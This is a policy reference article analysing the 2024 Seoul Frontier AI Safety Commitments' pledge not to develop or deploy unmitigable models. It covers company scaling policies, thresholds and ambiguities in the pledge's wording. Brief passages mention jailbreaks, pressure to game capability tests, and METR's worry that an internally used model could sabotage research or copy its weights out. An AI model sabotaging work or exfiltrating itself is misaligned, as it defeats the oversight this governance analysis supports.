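# The Seoul pledge not to develop or deploy AI models whose risks cannot be mitigated

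## The Seoul commitments and the sentence this reference is about

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are eight voluntary undertakings that sixteen AI companies agreed to on 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit. The pledge this report covers is the last sentence of Commitment IV, in which the companies "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if, "in the extreme", "mitigations cannot be applied to keep risks below the thresholds". The quotations come from AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy of the official text in an archive of AI policy documents.

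The other commitments are mostly about testing, written procedures and openness. Only commitment IV directly addresses the decision to build or release a model, and only its last sentence raises the possibility of not doing so at all. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) calls this pledge a strong pre-commitment that puts prevention ahead of commercial pressure to deploy. That description is generous, since each company sets its own thresholds and judges whether a model has crossed them.

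### The summit and the signatories

The United Kingdom and South Korea co-hosted the summit on 21 and 22 May 2024, six months after Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. President Yoon Suk Yeol and Prime Minister Rishi Sunak chaired a virtual session of world leaders on the first day. Ministers met on the second, with people from industry, universities and civil society. Companies and governments signed separate documents. China took part in the summit but did not sign the governments' Seoul Declaration, as *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI regulation, notes. But a Chinese company, Zhipu.ai, signed the company commitments.

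Nine of the other fifteen signatories were American (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, xAI and Inflection AI), according to the list accompanying the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*. Samsung Electronics and Naver signed from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Cohere from Canada and Mistral AI from France. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records only that "additional organisations" were added on 7 February 2025. MLex (2025), a news service that covers regulation, named the four additions the same day: the chipmaker Nvidia, the Californian start-up Magic, and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.ai. This brought the total to twenty signatories, three of them Chinese.

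The text describes the commitments as voluntary, so the signatories took on no legal duty. It sets no penalty for breaking them and names no body to check compliance. Approaches to meeting the commitments "may evolve" as the science does, provided the signatories publicly explain the changes and their reasons.

Each signatory did agree to publish a safety framework by the next summit, which France hosted in Paris in February 2025. A safety framework is a public document that sets out how a company assesses severe risks, where its thresholds lie and what it does when a model reaches one. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had such documents, and *From Turing to Tomorrow* traces the Seoul commitments back to them. By December 2025 twelve companies had published a safety framework, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that tests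 AI models for dangerous abilities and introduced the idea of such policies in 2023.

### From a frontier model to residual risk

The pledge builds on a series of earlier ideas and is hard to judge without them. A model that could help a novice make a biological weapon can serve as an example throughout.

The commitments cover only frontier models. The signatories defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models or systems that match or exceed the most advanced ones in existence. A model is the trained program itself, and a system is the model plus whatever the company builds around it, such as a chat interface, filters and tools. The standard rises as the most advanced models improve, so a model that counted as frontier in May 2024 would not count now.

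The company text does not define a severe risk, but governments gave two examples a day later, when 27 countries and the European Union signed the Seoul Ministerial Statement. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, they agreed that severe risks could come from a model able to give meaningful help to "non-state actors" seeking chemical or biological weapons, or from a model able to evade human oversight. The first example covers the novice with a biological weapon.

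Much of the relevant information is already on the internet, but a novice lacks the skill to find the right parts, put them in order and work out why an experiment has failed. A model might help with this. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe a study in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. They also report the counter-argument that a novice would still have to obtain equipment and restricted materials and carry out difficult procedures by hand. Extensive information about viruses therefore does not automatically make a model a severe risk, and somebody has to find out how much the model would help a novice.

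That is the purpose of a dangerous-capability evaluation, which tests whether a model has a skill that could contribute to severe harm. The most direct kind for this example is an uplift study, in which researchers give one group of people the model and another group only the internet, set both the same task, and compare how far they get. Treaties and national security laws prevent researchers from using the real task, and the results might be dangerous to publish, so they substitute something similar but harmless, such as growing low-risk bacteria. Bengio and colleagues report that earlier uplift studies, with small and perhaps unrepresentative groups, found little or no uplift, while a more recent one found that models without safeguards helped substantially. Developers also use written benchmarks and red-teaming, in which experts try to get dangerous help from the model.

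No single test can show whether a model has crossed the threshold. In its brief *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, advises companies to weigh several kinds of evidence together. It suggests looking at the points where weapon-makers usually get stuck: coming up with a workable idea, acquiring materials, designing and troubleshooting the weapon, and releasing it. The Forum concedes that nobody yet knows which combination of results is enough to show that a model has crossed the threshold.

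The threshold is the level, set by the company, at which a severe risk counts as intolerable unless the company adequately mitigates it. For biological weapons, the large developers have settled on much the same threshold. A model reaches it if it significantly helps people with limited scientific training to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat, compared with the other resources they could use. The details differ in the versions that the Frontier Model Forum collected in May 2025. OpenAI asked whether a model gives novices "meaningful" help beyond the tools available in 2021. Anthropic compared its models with the online resources of 2023, and assumed attackers with funding, up to a year to spend and no specialist expertise. Amazon compared its models with publicly available research and tools.

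These differences can change whether a model crosses a threshold. A model that becomes more helpful moves closer to a threshold measured against a fixed year, but it may not move closer to one measured against whatever is currently available, because the alternatives, including other companies' models, are improving too. The words "significant", "meaningful" and "material" also have no agreed measure, so two honest companies could run the same tests on the same model and disagree about whether it had crossed the threshold.

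If it has, the company turns to mitigations, which are any measures that lower the risk. It can train the model to refuse questions about weapons, filter the model's inputs and outputs, restrict the most sensitive uses to people it has vetted, and close the accounts of those who misuse the model. It also has to guard the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, because a thief who copies them can run the model without the company's filters. None of these measures is completely reliable. Users keep finding jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to answer what it should refuse, and Bengio and colleagues recommend thinking of safeguards as several imperfect layers.

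Commitment IV depends on the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after those mitigations. In the example, the company would have its red team test the protected model again. If the team can no longer get useful help towards a weapon, the company may judge that the residual risk is below the threshold and go ahead. If the team still can, the company adds mitigations and tests again. The pledge applies if the company has no more mitigations to add and the risk is still too high.

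Most companies define the biological threshold as a capability, and a filter on a model's answers does not change what the model is able to do. Under a literal reading of the pledge, a filter could therefore never bring a model back below such a threshold. Companies instead treat the capability threshold as the point at which safeguards become necessary, then ask whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A risk threshold, set as a likelihood or severity of harm, would fit the pledge's wording better, but the Frontier Model Forum considers these hard to estimate reliably. Signatories can use either kind of threshold, as long as it is possible to assess whether a model has breached it.

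Several companies went through most of this chain in 2025. Anthropic's tests could not confirm or rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached the company's threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so Anthropic released the model with its stricter set of protections. OpenAI did much the same with GPT-5-Thinking and ChatGPT Agent, and Google DeepMind added mitigations to Gemini 2.5 Deep Think after an early warning alert. Bengio and colleagues rightly give these as examples of precaution. In each case, the company also left the chain in the ordinary way, by finding safeguards it considered good enough and releasing the model.

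### The commitments around the pledge

The rest of the Seoul text matters here mainly because it supports the last sentence of commitment IV. Under commitment I, signatories assess the risks of their frontier models before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. A promise not to develop a model depends heavily on the assessments before and during training, since a company that tests only a finished model has already developed it. Under commitment II, signatories set thresholds and monitor how close a model is to them. They should take advice from trusted parties, including their home governments "as appropriate", and give specific examples of what would be intolerable. Under commitment III, they explain how they will choose and apply mitigations, including security for unreleased weights.

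Under commitment V, companies promise to keep investing in their ability to carry out the first four commitments. This matters to the pledge because a risk that companies cannot contain this year may be manageable the next. Under commitment VI, they assign roles, responsibilities and enough resources to keep the first five commitments. Otherwise, nobody would be responsible for holding a model back.

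The last two commitments concern what outsiders can find out. Under commitment VII, companies promise to be publicly transparent about how they carry out the others, except where disclosure would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit. They should still share the more detailed information with trusted parties such as their governments. A decision to abandon a model could plausibly fall under that exception, so public silence is weak evidence that no company has made such a decision. Under commitment VIII, companies explain how, "if at all", outsiders help assess the risks, whether the framework is adequate and whether the company follows it, so a company that involves no outsiders can meet this commitment by saying so.

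People close to the summit were already describing the pledge in different ways that week. Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, spoke of "thresholds of risk beyond which they won't release their models", which leaves out development. Yoshua Bengio, in a statement that the UK government published with the announcement, welcomed a promise to halt dangerous models "until they can make them safe", and added that regulation would have to accompany it. In the Frontier Model Forum's *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a key requirement of the commitments is to restrict development and public deployment until effective safeguards exist. Bengio and the Forum both describe something close to a pause, though the pledge does not use that word.

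So it is not obvious what the sentence requires of a company that reaches its own threshold, how far a promise not to develop a model differs from a promise to pause, or what a signatory should do when a competitor goes ahead with an equally dangerous model. The most basic question is whether the pledge has stopped any company from developing or deploying a model in the two and a half years since Seoul.

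## September 2023 to May 2024: the first company promises to pause

Three of the companies that signed in Seoul had already published rules for stopping work on a dangerous model. Anthropic published its rules in September 2023, OpenAI in December, and Google DeepMind on 17 May 2024, four days before the summit opened. All three have since rewritten their rules, and in February 2026 Anthropic gave up its promise to pause unilaterally.

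These early safety frameworks were scaling policies, in which a company allows itself to build or release stronger models only as it puts stronger safeguards in place. The pause clause matters most for the pledge. Under it, the company stops training or release when the safeguards are not ready in time.

### METR's case for deciding in advance

METR introduced the idea when it was still called ARC Evals. In the talk *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, Chris Painter of METR dates the idea to early 2023 and credits the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, among others, with advice. METR published its general argument on 26 September 2023, a week after Anthropic published the first policy.

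In *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), METR asked developers to state which capabilities they could handle safely with their current protections, and when continuing would be too dangerous without better ones. One of its examples was a model that could help a terrorist make a biological weapon. If the developer could not prevent that misuse, it would have to refrain from deploying the model, even internally. If it could not prevent theft of the model's weights, it would have to secure them as well as possible and stop developing models with such capabilities until its security was good enough.

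METR expected some capabilities to need protections far beyond those available. If a model could cause human extinction, adequate safeguards might depend on scientific advances that could take a long and unpredictable time. A policy might then commit the developer to pausing indefinitely.

Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, in *RSPs are pauses done right*, called the central idea "evaluation-gated scaling", meaning that a company's test results determine whether it may go on to a more capable model. METR hoped this would appeal both to people who wanted a moratorium and to people who thought it was too early to worry, since development would stop only if the tests found danger. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) later made the same case, that people can agree on how to respond to a danger without agreeing that it is imminent. The argument only works if the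 tests are accurate, and METR conceded that the science was very new and that nobody could be sure of catching early warning signs without constant false alarms.

Another reason to settle the conditions early is that the decision gets harder later. By the time a company discovers a dangerous capability, it has usually paid for much of the training and would like to use the result. When a model crosses a test threshold, the sensible response is often to pause and build a better test, because the original may have exaggerated the danger. But the company then designs the new test knowing which result it wants, and in March 2024 guidance, METR (2024) warned of "intense pressures" to produce that result or game the test. A public commitment made beforehand at least lets outsiders compare the company's decision with what it promised. Christiano similarly argued in *Thoughts on responsible scaling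 policies and regulation* (2023) that developers should name specific conditions for a pause, plan for one and be open about it with stakeholders, while aiming never to need it.

METR offered voluntary policies as a first step towards regulation, and did not think they would contain the risks. It also foresaw that cautious developers might slow down while incautious ones rushed ahead. It therefore suggested letting a developer keep scaling in some scenarios if other developers' scaling posed an unacceptable risk and it had exhausted every other way of preventing that risk, including advocating intensively for regulation. The developer would have to tell its employees, its board and state authorities that it was using this exception and that its own scaling was no longer safe.

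Holden Karnofsky, whom METR thanked for help with framing and language, looked back on these aims in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) and wrote that a substantial voluntary pause was "not a core goal". This fits METR's low expectations of voluntary action. But METR had listed readiness to pause as a key component of a good policy, so people who took the pause clauses at face value in 2023 were not misreading them.

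### Anthropic's safety levels and the pause they implied

Anthropic (2023) organised its first Responsible Scaling Policy around AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which it modelled loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological materials. Higher levels were for more dangerous models and required stricter safeguards. The policy concerned catastrophes on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

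| Level | What a model at this level could do |
|---|---|
| ASL-1 | Nothing that could lead to a catastrophe; a chess program, for example |
| ASL-2 | Show early signs of dangerous abilities, such as giving information about biological weapons that is too unreliable to be useful or that a search engine could supply |
| ASL-3 | Substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or show low-level autonomous abilities |
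| ASL-4 | Left undefined; Anthropic promised a definition before it trained any ASL-3 model |

Anthropic placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2. Each level required containment measures, mostly security against theft, before Anthropic trained a model at that level, and deployment measures before anyone used the model, including Anthropic's own staff. At ASL-3, for example, Anthropic had to have world-class experts attack the protected model and show that they could not get information that would significantly enable catastrophic misuse.

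The pause clause followed from this arrangement. Anthropic wrote that "we commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if "our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply with the safety procedures" for the level concerned. By scaling it meant any broad increase in a model's capabilities, whether from more computing power or better algorithms. In its announcement of the policy, Anthropic said that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" in that situation. The requirement was implicit because the levels required safeguards to be in place before the model, so training would have to wait if the safeguards were late. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement responding to the British government's interest in such policies, Anthropic called the commitment to pause perhaps the policy's most notable aspect.

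To know when to pause, Anthropic had to detect when a model was nearing the next level. It promised to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute and every three months. Effective compute counts improvements in training methods as if they were extra computing power. Anthropic aimed to set each test so that a model would fail it at about a sixth of the effective compute at which the real danger began. If that danger begins at 60 units, a model should fail at about 10. A model that passes just below 10 would be tested again just below 40, still short of 60. This margin depends on abilities growing fairly smoothly with compute, and Anthropic acknowledged that they might not during training.

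If a test did raise the alarm, Anthropic would first check whether it had the next level's containment measures. If so, it would activate them and continue training. If not, it would pause and study the model more closely, with three possible outcomes:

- The test had been too cautious and the model was not close to the next level. Anthropic would write new tests, update the policy and resume.
- The model was close to the next level. Training would stay paused until Anthropic had defined that level's successor where necessary and put the containment measures in place.
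- The model had already passed the next level. Anthropic would immediately lock down access to the weights, and senior staff, including the chief executive, would decide whether the danger justified deleting them.

METR's warning about pressure once a threshold is reached applies most to the outcome in which Anthropic rewrites the tests. The main check was that the board had to approve changes to the policy after consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with a role in choosing the board. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, during which customers would keep the models they already had. It hoped that tying further scaling to safety work would give it a commercial reason to do that work, and would start a "race to the top" if other developers adopted the same standard.

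The policy had one emergency exception. Anthropic could imagine "a substantial loosening of these restrictions" if a clearly bad actor, such as a rogue state, was scaling so recklessly that imminent global catastrophe was likely unless someone stopped it, and if AI would help in the defence. It would act only after consulting governmental authorities, and would make its case publicly as far as possible. Losing ground to a commercial rival would not meet this standard. Anthropic could also move a model down a level if defences improved or dangerous information became more widely available, but it would not count information that had spread through other companies' language models. Otherwise, it reasoned, each company could point to the others' dangerous models to justify its own.

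### OpenAI's two ceilings

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) rated models as low, medium, high or critical risk in four categories: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For weapons, a model was rated high if it gave meaningful help to someone with basic training, such as an introductory university biology course. It was rated critical if it gave that help even to people with no training, or if an expert could use it to develop a highly dangerous new threat.

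OpenAI planned to score every model twice. The pre-mitigation score would come from testing the most dangerous version its testers could produce without safeguards, including versions specially trained for misuse. The post-mitigation score would come from running the same tests after OpenAI had added its safeguards. A high pre-mitigation score would require the company to strengthen its security against theft, while the post-mitigation score would determine whether it could proceed.

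The rules allowed OpenAI to release a model only if it scored medium or lower after mitigation, and to continue developing it only if it scored no higher than high. OpenAI could therefore keep training a model that could help a biology student make a weapon, but could not release it until refusals, filters or a restriction to trusted users brought its score down to medium. OpenAI had to stop development only if the score after mitigation was critical, and even then it could continue work that made the model safer.

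This let OpenAI keep improving a model that it considered too dangerous to release. A reasonable argument for allowing this is that a model on a secure server endangers fewer people than one on the market, and researchers may need to work on it to make it safe. But OpenAI defined deployment as release for external impact, so its limit on deployment did not clearly cover use by its own staff, whereas Anthropic's deployment measures did cover internal use.

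OpenAI planned to act before a model exceeded its risk ceilings. In one of its worked scenarios, staff discover a better prompting technique and forecast that a model will reach "critical" cybersecurity risk within six months, once it finishes training. The company halts training until it has mitigations that will keep the risk at "high" or below. It then finds them, an outside auditor confirms them, and development can go ahead. The other scenario, about a highly persuasive model, also ends with adequate safeguards and approval. OpenAI gave no example in which mitigations fail, which is when its ceilings would matter most.

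Inside the company, a Safety Advisory Group would assess the evidence and make recommendations, treating a pause as "the last resort (but potentially necessary)". The chief executive or a designee would decide, and could do so without the group's participation. The board could reverse the decision. Although the rule was clear about scores, it therefore left considerable discretion to the people who assigned them.

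OpenAI kept the two ceilings after the Seoul summit and restated them in February 2025, in an update on its voluntary commitments before the Paris summit (OpenAI, 2025). It later replaced the four levels with two thresholds, as it explained in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*.

### Google DeepMind's hold, or additional protocols

*Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) announced Google DeepMind's policy on the Friday before the summit. Semafor's *Google DeepMind launches new framework to assess the dangers of AI models* reported that the company would discuss it in Seoul the following week.

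Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* called its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. To set one, the company identified a way a model could cause severe harm, then worked out the minimum capabilities the model would need to do so. DeepMind aimed to run early warning tests after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress, with enough margin to trigger a warning before a model reached a level.

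DeepMind wrote that if a model triggered that warning before the right safeguards were ready, "we would put on hold further deployment or development, or implement additional protocols". Its example of an additional protocol was a more precise early warning test, so DeepMind could respond to a warning by stopping, or by testing again and continuing. The additional protocols still had to ensure that no model reached a critical level without appropriate security, or was deployed at that level without appropriate safeguards. Even so, this was a weaker promise to stop than Anthropic's or OpenAI's. In an August 2024 comparison of the three policies, METR listed it with the other two as a condition for halting, which is fair to its purpose but makes it look firmer than it was.

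DeepMind had also not yet decided which safeguards were appropriate for each dangerous capability. It described five levels of security and four levels of deployment protection, but left matching them to capabilities for future work. It considered the technical means of reaching the highest level of deployment protection an open research problem. DeepMind called the framework exploratory and aimed to implement it by early 2025, so its rule for holding back a model was still a plan when Google signed the Seoul commitments.

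## May 2024: what the pledge says, phrase by phrase

The pledge is a single 27-word sentence, and almost every phrase can be read narrowly, which requires less of the company, or broadly. The notes to the commitments, in the copy that AGORA keeps, explain "frontier AI", "home governments" and thresholds, but not "develop", "deploy" or "mitigations". No court or regulator interprets the pledge. Each signatory therefore decides for itself what it has promised, and its reading can determine whether it develops or deploys a model.

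### "In the extreme"

A company could treat this phrase as an extra condition. If its model crossed a threshold and its mitigations fell slightly short, the company could argue that the situation was serious but not extreme, so the pledge did not apply yet. On the broad reading, the phrase only describes the rest of the sentence, because a company that has run out of ways to reduce an intolerable risk is already in an extreme situation.

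The broad reading makes more sense. A risk above the threshold is already intolerable by the company's own standard, and it would be strange to accept it just because it was not extreme. But people who summarised the pledge that week handled the phrase in different ways. In its press release, the UK government kept the original words in the opening summary but changed them to "in the most extreme circumstances" further down, which sounds more like a separate condition. The news agency AP applied "extreme" to the dangers, reporting that companies would act if they could not rein in "the most extreme risks". The law firm Freshfields left the phrase out of its summary, which amounts to the broad reading.

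### "Organisations commit"

The eight commitments mostly list things the companies "will" do, such as assess, set out, invest and explain. The companies "commit" to something only in the pledge, which makes it look like the firmest promise in the document. But the pledge comes at the end of a paragraph in which companies are to "set out explicit processes they intend to follow". A company could therefore argue that it keeps all of commitment IV by publishing a document with a stopping rule in it, whereas on the broad reading it has also promised to stop.

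Two other commitments support the broad reading. Under commitment VI, companies must "adhere to" the first five, and commitment VIII mentions outsiders who might assess a company's "adherence to that framework". Neither would make much sense if companies only had to publish a framework. However, commitment VI mentions only internal means of adherence, so under it each company checks its own compliance.

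### "Not to develop or deploy"

In ordinary English, a promise not to develop or deploy a model rules out both. But a company could read it as ruling out only whichever step would push the risk over the threshold. A model might be tolerable on a secure server but not after a public release, and the notes let companies define thresholds by "deployment contexts". A company could therefore set a threshold that only a public release would cross, and keep developing the model. OpenAI's 2023 rules already worked roughly like this for models it rated "high". The first reading is stricter, but it could also stop the research needed to make the model safe.

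The word "develop" raises a further puzzle. A company that tests only the finished model might discover that the promise applies only after breaking it. There are three ways to give the word some force:

- The company does not start training. It has to forecast the model's abilities, for example by testing earlier models and seeing how dangerous abilities grow with size. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), a guide to company safety practices published before the Bletchley summit, recommends such tests.
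- The company stops partway through training. It has to test the model at checkpoints that it has chosen in advance, which the same guide also recommends.
- The company stops improving a model that it has already trained. It does no more fine-tuning and adds no new tools, but the model still exists.

Forecasting is the only one of these that prevents the dangerous model from existing, but it is the least reliable. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) nevertheless recommends that companies forecast abilities and "avoid developing models that their mitigations cannot safely handle". METR's reason is that training is harder to undo than use. Taking a model off the market stops outsiders from misusing it through the company's service, and ending internal use stops staff from misusing it. But a company that only stops training still has the weights, and someone could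 steal them.

A company that relied on the third option could keep its promise while storing a model it considered too dangerous to develop further, because nothing in the pledge requires it to delete the weights. And since companies test before and during training only "as appropriate" under commitment I, a company can arrange its testing to leave only the third option.

It is unclear whether "deploy" includes internal deployment, and this ambiguity may matter more in practice. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) defines internal deployment as making an AI system available only within the organisation that developed it. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), frontier companies use their most advanced models this way for weeks or months before a possible release. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on governing internal deployment,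 predicts that the most advanced future systems will also be deployed inside the companies first.

Staff often work with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. METR worries that employees could misuse a powerful model, or that the model could pursue unintended goals, sabotage research or copy its weights out of the company. If "deploy" means only public release, the pledge would require the company to stop internal use only if that use counted as development.

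The Seoul text does not mention internal deployment. Anthropic's policy at the time covered use by its own staff, but OpenAI's did not clearly do so, which means two of the best-prepared signatories could read "deploy" differently. The UK government had listed "internal use" as a small-scale form of deployment in its guide seven months earlier. The Seoul text also calls models that are not yet public "unreleased", which suggests that "deploy" and "release" were not meant as synonyms. This evidence is not conclusive, but it favors reading "deploy" to include internal use.

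The pledge also leaves unclear whether deploying a model means launching it or keeping it available. AP wrote of companies "pulling the plug" on their systems, and *Tech companies have agreed to an AI ‘kill switch’* (Sloan, 2024) used a similar image. Both suggest that a company would switch off a model already in use. But if deploying only means launching, the pledge would not require a company to withdraw a model that it launched in good faith and later found to have a serious jailbreak. The promise to "keep" risks below the thresholds suggests that the commitment continues after launch, because a mitigation that worked at launch and has since failed no longer keeps the risk down.

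A company cannot withdraw a model once it has published the weights for anyone to download, so the pledge can only work for such models before release. The UK government's guide calls such a release irreversible deployment and notes that users may be able to remove the safeguards. This affects several signatories, including Meta and the Technology Innovation Institute. In statements released with the commitments, Meta praised its open-source Llama 3, and the institute said it was committed to open-sourcing its language models.

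### "At all"

A company that cannot make its model safe for the public might want to offer it to a few hundred vetted customers instead. The pledge allows this if restricting access, which is itself a mitigation, brings the risk below the threshold. If the risk is still too high, "at all" means that the company cannot offer the model even to those customers.

The company might still offer the same model in a different product. The pledge covers "a model or system", and the risk may come from the system, for example from giving the model internet access. The company could hold back that system and sell one without internet access. On a broad reading of the pledge, it would first have to assess the new system separately, since customers may be able to add internet access themselves.

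"At all" could also mean forever. The signatories set no time limit and describe no procedure for resuming work. But under commitment V they promise to keep identifying additional mitigations, so presumably a company may return to a model once it has a mitigation that works. The phrase is therefore clearer about what a company can do with a dangerous model than about how long the company must wait.

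### "If mitigations cannot be applied"

"Cannot" might mean that nobody knows how to reduce the risk enough, that the company does not yet know how, or that it knows how but finds the cost too high.

In many industries, regulators require companies to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable", which usually means reducing them until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) explains that regulators often combine this rule with an upper limit, above which a risk is unacceptable whatever it costs to reduce. The pledge resembles the upper limit, since it has no exception for expensive mitigations. But a company can still apply a mitigation that is expensive, so on a narrow reading the pledge does not apply to a company that could pay for adequate safeguards and refuses to.

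Timing causes a similar difficulty. Suppose a company is training a model that it cannot yet make safe, but expects its researchers to finish the necessary safeguards in six months. It could continue training on the grounds that mitigations can be applied later. A stricter company would say that mitigations cannot be applied until they exist. The stricter view is safer because, if the research fails, a company that kept training would have a dangerous model without the safeguards.

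The UK government's press release states this condition in two ways. The opening summary says companies will not proceed "if the risks cannot be sufficiently mitigated", which leaves out the thresholds and gives no standard for what is sufficient. Further down, the release says they will not proceed if mitigations "cannot keep risks below the thresholds". That version is clearer than the pledge itself, because it depends only on whether the mitigations work.

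### "To keep risks below the thresholds"

Each company sets its own thresholds. Freshfields correctly wrote of risks that each company deems intolerable. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* referred to "specific agreed-upon thresholds", which wrongly suggests that the signatories had settled on common limits. In their own statement the next day, governments agreed to develop shared thresholds, as the UK government announced. But Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) found in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* that no single authoritative set existed by January 2026.

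Under commitment II, a company should explain how it chose its thresholds and align them with relevant international agreements to which its home government is a party. It takes its government's advice only "as appropriate" and does not need its approval, so it can keep a threshold that the government considers too high.

A company can also acknowledge a risk without specifying a threshold for it. Jackson and colleagues report that Cohere, Naver and Nvidia did this with cyberattacks in their frameworks. On a narrow reading, the pledge cannot apply to that risk, because there is no level for it to stay below. On a broad reading, the company has already failed to keep commitment II, so it should not benefit from the omission.

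The notes add that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", but do not say who should be able to do so. If only the company's staff can assess this, outsiders have no way to know when the pledge applies. The UK government's earlier guide was more demanding, recommending observations specific enough that several people with the same information would agree on whether a model had crossed the threshold.

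### The sentence before the pledge

The pledge is easier to misread without the sentence before it, in which the companies promise to set out processes for proceeding "only if they assess that residual risks would stay below the thresholds". This puts the burden on showing safety. A company that does not know whether its model is safe enough should not proceed, because it has not made the required assessment. The pledge itself applies only when mitigations cannot keep risks below the thresholds, so it does not yet cover a company that is unsure whether they can.

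The two tests agree in clear cases and differ in between:

| Situation | "Only if they assess" | The pledge |
|---|---|---|
| The company finds that its safeguards keep the risk below the threshold | Proceed | Does not apply |
| The evidence is inconclusive | Do not proceed | Does not clearly apply |
| The company has not assessed the remaining risk | Do not proceed | Does not clearly apply |
| Adequate safeguards exist, but the company has not applied them | Do not proceed | Does not apply on a narrow reading |
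| No available safeguards bring the risk below the threshold | Do not proceed | Applies |

The sentence about assessment in commitment IV is therefore much stricter than the pledge. Companies that followed it would stop in every case the pledge covers and in several others. But its wording is softer, because the companies promise to set out processes "they intend to follow", whereas in the pledge they commit directly to not developing or deploying the model.

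The cases in between may become more common as models improve. A developer can try to show that a model is safe enough with a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system poses an acceptable risk. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), developers can already produce rudimentary safety cases, but the inner workings of frontier systems are opaque and their uses open-ended, so it is hard to predict whether and how they will cause harm. More advanced abilities could make an adequate safety case extremely difficult to produce. A company that couldn't produce one could not honestly say that the risk was below its threshold, but it might also be unable to show that the risk was above it.

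The strict test also has a weakness, because it requires the company to make an assessment without saying how confident the company has to be. One company might want near certainty, while another might proceed because it thought the risk was probably low enough. Koessler and colleagues warn that a threshold gives companies an incentive to produce artificially low risk estimates, and that uncertain methods make this easy. Regulators could check the estimates themselves or require outside assessors. Under the Seoul commitments, companies consider outside evaluations "as appropriate".

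### What a company may change later

The preamble allows companies' approaches to "evolve" with the science if the companies publish their reasons. This covers their approaches to three outcomes: managing risks effectively, being accountable for doing so, and being transparent about it.

Allowing some change makes sense. The UK government's guide had already suggested that companies refine their thresholds periodically, because nobody could predict what future models would be able to do. A company that learns a danger is greater than it thought should be able to lower its threshold without waiting for another summit.

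But the preamble describes these approaches "as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII", and the pledge is in paragraph IV. On a strict view, a company may change its tests, safeguards and thresholds but must keep the pledge. On a looser view, the pledge is itself one of the approaches, so a company may replace it with something else it considers effective, as long as it explains why. The literal wording favours the looser view, which is a serious weakness in a promise meant to hold when keeping it is expensive.

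The preamble's reference to science somewhat limits when a company can raise its threshold. It clearly covers a change made because new research showed that an attack was harder than expected, but a change made because a delay would cost too much would be hard to justify as a response to the science. In practice, though, a company only has to publish reasons for the change, because the signatories appointed nobody to judge them.

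### An invented example

Suppose a company sets its threshold at a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that a model will lead to a mass-casualty event, and estimates that the chance would be 1 in 500 without mitigations. Real companies rarely use such numbers. In the comparison by Jackson and colleagues, for example, seven companies define their cyber thresholds by what a model can do.

The company has to cut the risk by more than a factor of twenty, from 1 in 500 to below the threshold of 1 in 10,000. The table also includes a looser threshold of 1 in 4,000, which the company will consider later.

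| Effect of mitigations | Remaining yearly risk | With a threshold of 1 in 10,000 | With a threshold of 1 in 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 500 | Stop | Stop |
| Fivefold reduction | 1 in 2,500 | Stop | Stop |
| Tenfold reduction | 1 in 5,000 | Stop | Go |
| Thirtyfold reduction | 1 in 15,000 | Go | Go |
| Fortyfold reduction | 1 in 20,000 | Go | Go |

If the best available mitigations cut the risk tenfold, the remaining risk is twice the threshold. The company cannot assess that the risk is below the threshold, and it has no further mitigations to apply, so it must stop under both sentences. If the mitigations cut the risk thirtyfold, it can go ahead.

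If the company only knows that the reduction is between fivefold and fortyfold, the remaining risk is between 1 in 2,500 and 1 in 20,000, a range that includes the threshold. A cautious company would stop because it could not rule out the higher risk. A less cautious one might take the middle of the range, a reduction of 22.5 times, and get a risk of 1 in 11,250, which is just low enough. But if it averaged the two risks instead of the two reductions, it would get about 1 in 4,400, which is far too high. The Seoul text does not specify which method to use. None of these cases clearly triggers the pledge, because the company has not shown that its mitigations are inadequate.

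This is partly why Koessler and colleagues advise against letting numerical thresholds alone settle such decisions while the estimates are so unreliable. They recommend using numerical thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then relying mainly on the capability thresholds. The pledge is less flexible, because a company that chooses a numerical threshold has promised not to develop or deploy a model if it cannot keep the risk below that number.

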